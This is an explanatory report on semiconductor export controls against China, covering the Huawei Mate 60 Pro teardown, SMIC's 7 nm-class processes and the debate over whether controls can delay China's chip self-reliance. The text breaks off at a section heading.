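# Can Export Controls Delay China's Chip Self-Reliance? The Huawei Mate 60 Pro, SMIC and the Evidence Since

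## How advanced chips are made and what the export controls restrict

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since 2019 the United States has used them to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make such chips, from Chinese buyers. The Netherlands and Japan later added their own controls. China's government has worked towards self-reliance in chips, meaning the ability to design and make the chips the country needs without inputs that foreign governments can withhold. It had put more than $100 billion into that effort by 2023, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

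On 29 August 2023 Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms networks, launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, had made its processor on a 7-nanometre-class process, which US officials had meant to keep out of SMIC's reach through export controls. Some analysts conclude that China will reach self-reliance in chips whatever the US does. Others argue that controls can still delay it for years, because SMIC made the processor on foreign machines and needs more of them to advance further. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how chips are made and exactly what the controls restrict.

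### From design to finished chip

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, designed the Mate 60 Pro's processor. A modern processor holds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and engineers lay them out with electronic design automation software. CSIS found that only American companies, the largest being Synopsys and Cadence, had mature software for designing 7 nm chips. US rules have barred these companies from renewing Huawei's licences since 2020. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used a pirated version, but nobody has confirmed this.

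A design company sends its layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC leads this business by a wide margin, followed by South Korea's Samsung. Huawei was a TSMC customer until the US rules of 2020. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds several hundred phone processors on it.

A chip factory builds chips in layers. A deposition machine lays a thin film over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine (a scanner) projects the pattern for that layer onto the photoresist. A developing chemical washes part of the photoresist away. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it, leaving the pattern. Inspection machines look for defects and check that the new layer lines up with those below.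 The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of patterned layers, over several months.

Companies from three countries sell most of these machines. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, though Nikon and Canon of Japan also make scanners. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching, and KLA of the United States leads in inspection. China's best-known toolmakers are Naura and AMEC.

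In the last stage, packaging, a company cuts the wafer into separate chips and mounts each one on a base that protects it and connects it to the rest of the device. ASE of Taiwan is the largest packaging specialist, but JCET of China is among the leaders, so China depends less on other countries for this step than for any other. Packaging is harder for AI chips because the processor must sit right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of that memory.

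### Nodes, light and yield

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a node name, such as 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. The number was once the size of part of the transistor, but it no longer corresponds to any feature on the chip, and one company's 7 nm-class process may not match another's.

This makes it hard to base a legal limit on a node's name. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the main US rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers processors at a node of "16/14 nanometers or less", but also any with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. Nearly every process at 16 nm and below uses such transistors, so a factory gains nothing by renaming its process. For memory chips, the rule uses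 features that can be counted or measured. It covers NAND, the memory that stores files, at 128 layers or more, and DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern.

The wavelength of a scanner's light strongly affects how fine a pattern it can print. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and shine it through a film of water to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light. Only ASML sells EUV scanners, and it has never shipped one to China. A factory without EUV can still make 7 nm-class chips by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser steps. TSMC was doing so in volume by 2018. CSIS noted that EUV made the work faster and more reliable, and therefore cheaper.

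Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. A foundry's costs are per wafer, so yield largely determines the cost of each working chip. CSIS uses working figures of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer and 550 Huawei phone processors per wafer. At those figures, each processor costs about $18 if they all work, and each working one costs about $36 if only half do. AI chips are far larger than phone processors, so the same density of defects reduces their yield more, because a single flaw can ruin a larger piece of the wafer.

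### Four meanings of self-reliance

People who argue over whether China is self-reliant in chips often mean different things by "self-reliant." They may mean that Chinese companies design the chips, that factories in China make them, or that those factories run on Chinese machines. The most demanding definition is that Chinese suppliers make the parts inside the machines.

Huawei's phones show that designing an advanced chip, manufacturing it and building the manufacturing equipment are separate capabilities. In late 2018, only Huawei and Apple sold phones with 7 nm processors. HiSilicon had designed Huawei's processor, but TSMC had made it in Taiwan. The Mate 60 Pro's 7 nm processor was both designed and made in China, but China still needed foreign equipment to make it. In 2023 interviews, industry experts consistently told CSIS that all of China's toolmakers together could not produce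 even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm foundry needs. That figure is rough, since it comes from interviews and counts types of machine rather than money spent, but China would still have depended on foreign equipment even if the true share were much higher.

A machine assembled in China can still depend on foreign lasers, optics, pumps and valves. American toolmakers also buy many of their components and subsystems abroad. The Commerce Department addressed China's reliance on foreign parts in October 2022, when it began to require a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that the seller knows will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment, or parts for it, in China. Chip factories also depend on specialised materials. Japanese companies supply most of the world's advanced photoresist, which a factory needs regardless of who built its machines.

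### How US rules reach foreign factories

The basic US instrument is the Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may sell controlled items without a licence. Under the legal test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), which added SMIC, an organisation can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming so. The Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) had added Huawei in May 2019 because prosecutors had charged the company with breaking US sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation, grounds unrelated to chipmaking.

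A listing covers only items "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which in 2019 excluded many products. Intel and Qualcomm kept selling Huawei many chips that they made outside the United States. Huawei also designed replacements with American software and had them made by foreign foundries that used a lot of American equipment.

The Commerce Department closed this route by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) illustrates the version for Huawei with a foreign company that makes chips outside the United States, using a design from a listed company such as Huawei. The foundry contains equipment that is a product of specified US technology and is essential to making the chip to its specifications (testing equipment counts). The finished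 chip is then subject to US rules, even if no American handles it. The example fits TSMC making chips for HiSilicon, though it names neither company.

Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. The department closed this gap three months later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The ban then covered everything made with controlled US technology, whether or not Huawei had designed it, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's client note *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei*.

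### The controls from 2019 to 2024

A licence requirement is less strict than a ban, and its effect depends largely on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they normally refuse them.

| Date | Who acted, and against whom | What they restricted | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The Dutch government, against buyers in China | EUV scanners: it did not renew ASML's export licence. CSIS dates an informal US–Dutch agreement to early 2020 | DUV scanners, including the best immersion models |
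| May 2019 | Bureau of Industry and Security, against Huawei and 68 affiliates, HiSilicon among them | "All items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial | Chips made abroad and outside US jurisdiction; for a time, support for existing networks under a temporary licence |
| May 2020 | US Commerce Department, against Huawei and 114 affiliates | Foreign-made chips to Huawei's designs, where the foundry relies on US-derived equipment | Chips that others had designed; orders already in production, if they shipped before 14 September 2020 |
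| August 2020 | Bureau of Industry and Security, against Huawei and its affiliates, with 38 more added | All goods made with controlled US technology, whoever designed them | Sales under licence, mostly of less advanced chips; use of Huawei's stockpile |
| December 2020 | Bureau of Industry and Security, against SMIC and ten related companies | Items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV: presumption of denial | Everything else, if officials approved it case by case |
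| October 2022 | Bureau of Industry and Security, against all of China | Advanced computing chips and computers containing them; certain deposition machines; any US-controlled item for a factory known to make chips past the thresholds for logic, NAND or DRAM; help from "U.S. persons" to such factories | Chips below the performance limits; most equipment for factories known to make only older chips; case-by-case licences for plants in China with US or allied owners |
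| July 2023 | Japan, against buyers outside a list of trusted countries, so China without naming it | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without a licence | Equipment outside the 23 types; sales under licence |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands, against buyers outside the European Union | The most advanced immersion DUV scanners and some deposition machines, without a licence | Older immersion scanners; deliveries under existing licences until 1 January 2024 |
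| October 2023 | US Commerce Department, against China and several dozen other countries | More AI chips, through new limits on total performance and on performance per area; more equipment, including some older immersion scanners bound for advanced Chinese factories | Weaker chips; equipment for factories making older chips |
| December 2024 | US Commerce Department, against China, with 140 additions to the Entity List | High-bandwidth memory; 24 further types of equipment; some foreign-made equipment, through new direct product rules | Equipment from exempt countries, Japan and the Netherlands among them, under their own rules; older equipment for unlisted factories |

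The wording of the SMIC entry limited its effect. A Commerce official called the 10 nm limit a "forward-looking technology redline" and told reporters that SMIC would need a US tool to cross it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). But hardly any tool is "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory moving between advanced nodes and the older ones just above them can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment. Companies pointed this out in their licence applications, and officials often agreed. Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for suppliers to SMIC. They did not routinely refuse licences for SMIC's most advanced plants until after August 2021. The December 2020 entry definitely blocked little besides EUV, which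 the Dutch were already withholding.

In its October 2022 rules, the department replaced that test with one based on what the factory makes. A seller that knows a Chinese plant produces 14 nm processors needs a licence to ship it anything under US jurisdiction, even a spare part. For chipmaking equipment and related items, the seller needs a licence even if it doesn't know what the plant makes. These rules are much stricter on paper, but they depend on what sellers know and what Chinese buyers tell them. They also left SMIC largely free to buy machines from Dutch and Japanese companies until those governments acted in 2023.

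### Finished chips and the means of making them

The October 2022 package restricted China's access to finished chips, which keeps Chinese companies from buying computing power now. It also restricted access to machines, parts, software and expert help, which was meant to keep China from making its own substitutes later.

Finished chips are much harder to police than chipmaking machines, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Factories make chips by the millions, and smugglers can hide them inside other equipment. The machines sell in small numbers and are heavy and difficult to move, install and maintain. Among the paper's examples, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend AI chips, and prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over $390 million worth of servers containing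 banned Nvidia chips. A company can also rent time on chips in a data centre abroad without importing anything. A US rule of November 2026 on remote computing addresses this practice.

Chipmaking machines also need constant servicing, which leaves their owners vulnerable to controls. US officials made use of this in 2022. They let suppliers keep repairing advanced computing chips that had reached China lawfully, and updating their software, but made no such exception for the deposition machines they had just put under control. They also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before servicing even wholly foreign equipment in an advanced Chinese factory. Dutch and Japanese officials had no equivalent power when their own rules began. The MATCH Act, a US bill of April 2026, would press allies to restrict servicing as well as sales.

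A ban on chips can take effect with the next shipment, but controls on machines work more slowly because chipmakers in China can keep using the scanners they already have. SMIC bought equipment rapidly both before and after its 2020 listing, and by October 2022 it already owned nearly everything it needed to make 7 nm-class chips.

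## What the Huawei Mate 60 Pro showed about SMIC

Few people outside the chip industry realised how far SMIC had got until Huawei sold a phone containing one of SMIC's new chips. The Mate 60 Pro went on sale on 29 August 2023 without Huawei's usual publicity. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China that day, as Hogan noted in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (2023). Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but published nothing about its processor's power, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). The box described it as a 4G phone, TRT World reported.

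Buyers soon posted speed tests suggesting that the phone could download data faster than the best 5G models. This was surprising because the US controls of 2020 had nearly ended Huawei's 5G phone business. Huawei had switched its flagship phones to processors from the US company Qualcomm, which could sell it only 4G versions, according to Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. Early in 2023, it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year, according to CSIS.

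The Mate 60 Pro's processor might have come from Huawei's old stock, or it might have been a new 5G chip made in China. Huawei had hoarded TSMC-made chips before the ban and had released limited batches of 5G phones with them. Perez, Butts and Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts disagreed about who could have made a new chip. One credited SMIC and its DUV scanners, while another thought Huawei had built the chip itself.

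TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart and sells its findings, had removed the processor from a Mate 60 Pro at its Ottawa offices by 3 September. The next day, six days after the phone's launch, it reported that the chip was new. HiSilicon had designed the chip, called the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC had made it on N+2, the second generation of its 7 nm-class process.

The chip seemed to catch the US government off guard. On 6 September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, declined to comment on it until officials knew more. Yet research firms had told Reuters in July that they expected Huawei to return to 5G phones within the year with chips from SMIC. CSIS found that Chinese executives were discussing the same reports in public that month.

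### How a laboratory identifies a chip's maker

Technicians first remove the epoxy package to expose the die, the bare piece of silicon. Markings on the die can help identify a chip, but in this case they were misleading. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes that they resembled the markings in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021, which used the TSMC-made Kirin 9000. Based on its markings alone, the new chip could have been mistaken for old stock.

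TechInsights, however, measured the die at 107 square millimetres, against 105 for the Kirin 9000. Copies of one design are all the same size, so even this 2 percent gap meant that it was a different chip. The gap was still surprisingly small, because TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 on a 5 nm process, and the same circuits would take up considerably more room on a 7 nm-class one. Huawei evidently left some of them out. Ahmad and Wagner count three AI cores in the Kirin 9000 but only two in the chips that SMIC made on N+2, a cut they attribute to saving area.

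TechInsights identifies who made a die by comparing its fine structure with that of chips it has dissected before. Foundries differ in the materials they use and in how they shape and stack transistor features. Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, says in *Huawei Strikes Back* that the Kirin 9000S had the "fingerprints" of SMIC's process. TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers, so most outsiders had to take the identification on trust, but SemiAnalysis, a competitor with its own teardown laboratory, also attributes the chip to SMIC's N+2 process.

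To identify the process node, TechInsights used a microscope to measure the pitch, or spacing, of the chip's transistor gates, fins (the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current) and lowest metal wires. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those TechInsights had seen in 5 nm chips.

Shorter standard cells fit more logic into the same area of a chip, even if the pitches stay the same. Standard cells are small blocks of transistors, all the same height, that designers place side by side in rows to build logic. Hutcheson reports that cells on N+2 were shorter than on SMIC's previous process, N+1, and that this was why TechInsights gave the newer process a new name.

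Later measurements allow a rough comparison with TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner put the N+2 cell at 252 nm tall, and their figures imply a gate pitch of about 63 nm. For the densest version of TSMC's first 7 nm process, WikiChip lists 240 nm and 57 nm. Multiplying height by gate pitch gives SMIC's cells about 16 percent more area than TSMC's. This overstates the difference somewhat, because SMIC used layout techniques that pack cells closer together. N+2 was therefore a 7 nm-class process, though probably slightly less dense than the one TSMC had used in volume production since 2018.

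### The 7 nm-class chips SMIC had already made

SMIC was making 7 nm chips at least two years before the phone appeared. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reported in July 2022 that TechInsights had bought a bitcoin-mining chip on the open market and traced it to a 7 nm process at SMIC. The customer, MinerVa, said the chip had been in production since July 2021. SemiAnalysis at first called the process N+2, but it and TechInsights now call it N+1.

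Observers disagreed about whether SMIC's N+1 process should be called 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that its gate and metal pitches matched those of TSMC's older 10 nm process and that its fin pitch was looser. But its cells were six wiring tracks tall, the same as in TSMC's 7 nm process, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10 nm process. SMIC could fit 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, close to the density of Samsung's and TSMC's first 7 nm processes. Jones accepted the label on that basis. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, reported that TechInsights reached the same conclusion from the height and width of the cells.

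Jones thought the wide gate pitch showed that SMIC was still struggling to get acceptable performance from its transistors, and that its obvious next step was to tighten the pitches to match TSMC's. He considered a second-generation 7 nm process a reasonable goal for 2023. SMIC met that date, though it tightened the gate pitch only part of the way to TSMC's. The process itself would have been little surprise to anyone who had followed the 2022 reports closely.

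MinerVa's chip measured 19.3 square millimetres, less than a fifth the size of the Kirin 9000S, and one mining machine held 360 of them. Mining chips also lack dense blocks of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor, and CSIS says this is why they are easier to manufacture. TechInsights had been cautious about N+1 for the same reason. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* said only that the chip might be leading to "a true 7nm process", one that could shrink memory cells as well as logic.

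SMIC's N+2 process included the memory. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* called N+2 the most advanced process without EUV that the company had found at a Chinese foundry in a commercial product, and said it could support everything a complete phone processor needs. The paper lists hundreds of manufacturing steps. Huawei had also put the 5G modem on the same die as the processor, which Apple had not yet done.

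Expectations about quantity had also been low. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt answered a 2022 question for TechInsights about why SMIC did not advertise its 7 nm process. He said nobody outside could know, but he expected its capacity to be "very limited" without EUV. A niche mining chip was consistent with that, but a flagship phone was harder to explain because Huawei would not normally launch one unless it expected to have millions of processors.

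### Whose machines made the Kirin 9000S

Abt explained that a teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but cannot show which machines made it. Most public information about the machines comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters and researchers.

Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that SMIC had used DUV scanners from ASML, along with tools from other companies, according to PhoneArena's *New report claims controversial Huawei chip was made using ASML machine*. Five months later, Koc and Hawkins (2024) named two of those other companies, the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*. Some of their sources said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 rules banned such sales. SMIC, Huawei and Lam did not respond to the reporters, and Applied Materials declined to comment.

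Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but this one fits the other evidence. CSIS points out that no 7 nm factory in the world runs without American technology. The only Chinese candidate to supply the lithography scanners was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which Koc and Hawkins place a few generations behind ASML. SMIC did not need to risk using a Chinese scanner, because it could still buy good foreign ones. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, identify the relevant ASML model as the 1980i, which TSMC had used to raise its own 7 nm output to more than 100,000 wafers a month. They had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners from ASML.

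The TechInsights headline *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* is misleading. According to the article itself, SMIC lacked only "the most advanced" equipment. It reached 7nm without EUV lithography, but with equipment from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam.

It is less clear whether SMIC got all of its machines honestly. Patel and colleagues allege that it told suppliers it wanted equipment for 28 nm chips and then used it for 7 nm, which is plausible because most of the same machines can do both. Patel and colleagues offered no documents, however, and CSIS's industry sources disagreed about diversion. One called illegal diversion of spare parts and materials "rampant", while others said that rumours about whole machines were entirely false and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts. Even if SMIC bought its machines lawfully,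 the chip would still not have been lawful under US rules, because the foreign direct product rule for Huawei applies no matter when the foundry bought its American equipment. CSIS concluded that SMIC appeared to have broken that rule.

Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC also received substantial technical advice from foreigners both before and after October 2022, although after that date the advisers were no longer Americans. The phone contained memory chips from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said that it had stopped doing business with Huawei and was investigating how its chips got into the phone. But according to Patel and colleagues, the chips that connect the modem to the antenna, which many observers had thought China could not make, came from Chinese suppliers.

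### What the phone proved, and what people inferred from it

The teardown proved that SMIC could make a complex 7 nm-class processor without EUV. Many commentators had thought this impossible, or at least uneconomical, which evidently surprised Hutcheson. His colleague Dick James wrote in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that both TSMC and Intel had made 7 nm products with DUV scanners, though he expected the method to take longer and probably to yield fewer working chips.

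*Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan, who argued that withholding EUV could never have held SMIC at 14 nm because EUV is optional at 7 nm. SMIC could reach 7 nm without it by running the lithography step "four times or more". The essay also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that 7 nm had always been within reach of the tools SMIC owned and that the controls would make 5 nm much harder. The phone bears out Thompson's claim about 7 nm, but his claim about 5 nm depends on what SMIC did next.

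Patel and colleagues took a harsher view, declaring in their subtitle that US sanctions had failed. They were right if the test is the government's stated aim, because Washington had set the limit at 14 nm and SMIC was well past it. They also predicted that Huawei and SMIC would produce a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 if the rules stayed the same. No measurement of the Kirin 9000S could support that prediction, because it rests on an estimate of the limits of the same scanners.

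Raimondo drew the opposite conclusion. After the phone came out, she promised the "strongest possible" action to protect national security. In April 2024 she told CBS News that "the export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good" as American ones, as Manners (2024) reported in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*. She added that it was "years behind".

She was right about the gap, although its size depends on what one compares. Hutcheson put the chip two to two-and-a-half generations behind Apple's and Samsung's. Bloomberg's story on the teardown, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Huawei Teardown Shows Chip Breakthrough in Blow to US Sanctions*, put it five years behind the cutting edge. Patel and colleagues found that it performed about as well as Qualcomm chips one or two years old. The first two estimates describe the manufacturing process, while the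 third describes the finished chip, in which HiSilicon's good design made up for some of what SMIC lacked.

The gap alone does not show that the controls caused it. SMIC began selling 14 nm chips in 2019, a year after TSMC began mass-producing 7 nm chips, so it was already far behind when EUV was the only technology it had lost access to. Losing EUV may still have mattered a great deal. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been ready to ship EUV scanners to China and that SMIC was planning to develop a process for them with European laboratories. If the Dutch government had allowed the exports, SMIC might have narrowed the gap by 2023, but nobody can tell from the chip by how much.

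Hutcheson told Bloomberg that SMIC's advances were on an "accelerated trajectory" and that it seemed to have dealt with the problems that had been lowering its 7 nm yield. The dates partly fit his description. SMIC went from 14 nm in 2019 to N+1 in 2021, skipping a full 10 nm generation. It then took two more years to reach N+2, an improved process still in the 7 nm class. Its progress was steady, and fast for a company under sanctions, but the second step was smaller than the first and took about as long.

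Gregory Allen argued in the CSIS analysis that showing the controls have not achieved all of their aims does not show that they are strategically useless. He was frank about the failure. The October 2022 rules were meant to push China's most advanced chipmakers back to a level before 14 nm. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of storage chips, did have to drop a planned 232-layer product, perhaps only temporarily, but SMIC advanced.

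Allen's dates also show which controls the phone tested. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. It had most of its machines before October 2022, and the Japanese and Dutch rules came too late to affect the phone. The Kirin 9000S is therefore strong evidence against the licensing policy of 2020 and 2021, under which officials approved most of what SMIC needed. It is much weaker evidence about a joint ban by all three governments, which did not yet exist. It also counts against one part of the 2022 rules, since SMIC kept an advanced production line running for most of a year after American engineers left.

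### Yield, volume and cost

Nobody could work out SMIC's yield from a few phones, and estimates varied widely. Industry sources told CSIS that it was roughly 50 percent, compared with 76 percent for TSMC's 7 nm process in 2017. Some commentators put it at 10 percent. Patel and colleagues dismissed that figure and judged the yield good, though they admitted that their evidence was indirect. Contacts in China had told them the yield was good and had quoted a defect rate about twice TSMC's on comparable processes. The transistors looked clean and uniform in TechInsights' published images. Phones tested by users in China also varied little in performance, which suggested that SMIC did not have to accept weak chips to get enough of them.

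Sales figures do not establish SMIC's yield either. Huawei sold 1.6 million Mate 60 Pros in six weeks, according to *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips* (Lim, 2024). Using CSIS's working figure of 550 processors per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 5,800 wafers for those phones at a 50 percent yield, or about 29,000 at 10 percent. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC was then using roughly a third of its capacity of 35,000 wafers a month for 7 nm chips. At that rate, 5,800 wafers would have taken about two weeks and 29,000 about two and a half months. SMIC could have made enough processors before the launch at either yield if it had started early enough.

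US Commerce Department officials focused on volume, saying that they had seen no evidence of SMIC making 7 nm chips "at scale". That claim is hard to disprove without a figure for "scale". Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, was more specific in January 2024, telling Bloomberg that if SMIC tried to go further without EUV, "the yield is going to kill you". He had a commercial interest in how governments judged ASML's machines, and his warning was about chips more advanced than the Kirin 9000S.

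Cost may matter less to SMIC than to an ordinary company. CSIS calculated that, at $10,000 a wafer, a subsidy of $4.2 billion a year would pay for the entire output of a 7 nm factory making 35,000 wafers a month. That is small compared with the more than $100 billion China had already put into chips. James likewise argued that a state that wants the chips for its own security can ignore the losses. The fact that the phone went on sale shows that someone was willing to pay for the chip, but not whether SMIC made any money on it.

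### The Pura 70 and the same process again

Huawei's next flagship phone, the Pura 70, went on sale in April 2024. Some reporters had expected a 5 nm chip. TechInsights took the phone apart, found the Kirin 9010, and concluded with "high confidence" that SMIC had again used N+2 to make it. Huawei had improved the design, but the chip was slower than Qualcomm's 2022 Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 and used 30 percent more power, according to Sohail in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*. Wccftech reported from another TechInsights teardown that the Kirin 9020, used in the Mate 70 phones of late 2024, had a 15 percent larger die but the same minimum feature sizes. SMIC's next process, N+3, did not appear in a Huawei phone until the Mate 80 Pro Max, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) examined in December 2025.

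These later chips make it hard to dismiss the Mate 60 Pro as a one-off. Huawei shipped 11.7 million phones of all kinds in the first quarter of 2024, 70 percent more than a year earlier, although experts had doubted that it and SMIC could keep producing such processors in quantity. Lim concluded that Chinese chipmakers either had solved their production problems or were willing to bear the extra cost. The later chips also weaken the claim that SMIC was accelerating, because it used a single process for three successive flagship processors spread over more than a year.

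## The case that China's chip self-reliance cannot be stopped

Huawei's run of phones with SMIC processors persuaded many people that Washington cannot keep China from becoming self-reliant in chips, but the argument is older than the phones. In September 2022, a month before the broad US controls on China, Carnegie China researchers Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher warned in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* that limits on older chipmaking equipment could defeat their own purpose. They wanted Washington to concentrate on advancing its own technology instead.

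People who take this view make one or more of three claims: that China will succeed whatever other countries do, that export controls make it succeed sooner, and that selling China finished chips would keep it dependent on American suppliers. They often treat these as a single argument, but the claims support different policies and partly contradict each other.

### Inevitability, acceleration and dependence

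Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that limiting immersion lithography "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" the country from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. In the CSIS paper on the limits of chip controls, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They expect Chinese companies to get round missing technology with new research or clumsier methods. The resulting chips may cost more to make, but if they are nearly as good, they will win customers, and the sales will fund the next round of investment.

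If China's chip self-reliance is inevitable, the policy that follows is to spend far more on American and allied research, factories and engineers, which does not require lifting the controls. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China and recommends combining targeted controls with investment at home. The belief that China will succeed can even justify stricter controls. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, says Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build an industry that pushes ASML out of the market. He concludes that ASML should stop selling them to China, though a shareholder could accept the same prediction and conclude that ASML should sell as many as possible now.

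Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of rival tools. In May 2026 he asked Reuters how long a person stuck in a desert without food would take to plant a garden, and called it "a matter of survival", according to Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*. Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China* reports his view that governments may restrict some technologies for legitimate security reasons, but that excessive restriction leads to desperation and, in time, strong competitors. This points towards keeping the existing limits and continuing to sell China older tools.

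The main proponent of the dependence claim is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the US company that designs the leading AI chips. In *‘I take full responsibility’*, his statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang warned that restricting US suppliers could give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and develop rival standards. He compared this with 5G networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. Software is a large part of the argument. Castro (2026) recalls in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese developers used to build their AI programs around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company has a good reason to keep buying the chips its code is written for, so one that has rewritten years of CUDA code for Huawei's Ascend chips has a good reason not to return to Nvidia.

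Huang therefore wants to sell chips to China, though he accepts that national security rules out some sales and that Americans should get the best chips first. But he told reporters in December 2025 that Nvidia could not degrade the chips it sells to China, because buyers there would refuse them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). That leaves a fairly narrow range of chips that are better than Huawei's but not as good as what Americans can buy.

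If China will replace foreign chips whatever anyone does, selling it chips can only postpone that, not keep it dependent indefinitely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has come close to claiming both that China will replace foreign chips regardless and that sales will keep it dependent. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports that he said in May 2026 that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and so did not need Nvidia's. By December he was telling Congress that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, as Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports. The most charitable reading is that China has enough chips for its security needs, which he also mentioned in May, but its companies would still rather buy American ones.

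Huang's argument is also hard to reconcile with ASML's. SMIC uses ASML's scanners to make Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's. A government that believed Huang would therefore have reason to let China buy more Nvidia processors and fewer ASML scanners. US policy in 2026 looked a bit like this. Officials licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, while Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial.

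People who argue that export controls speed up China's chip self-reliance assume that policy can change when China succeeds. If some controls bring that date forward, others might delay it. Proponents of the argument have to show that the extra effort a ban prompts outweighs what China loses from it.

### How a ban creates captive customers

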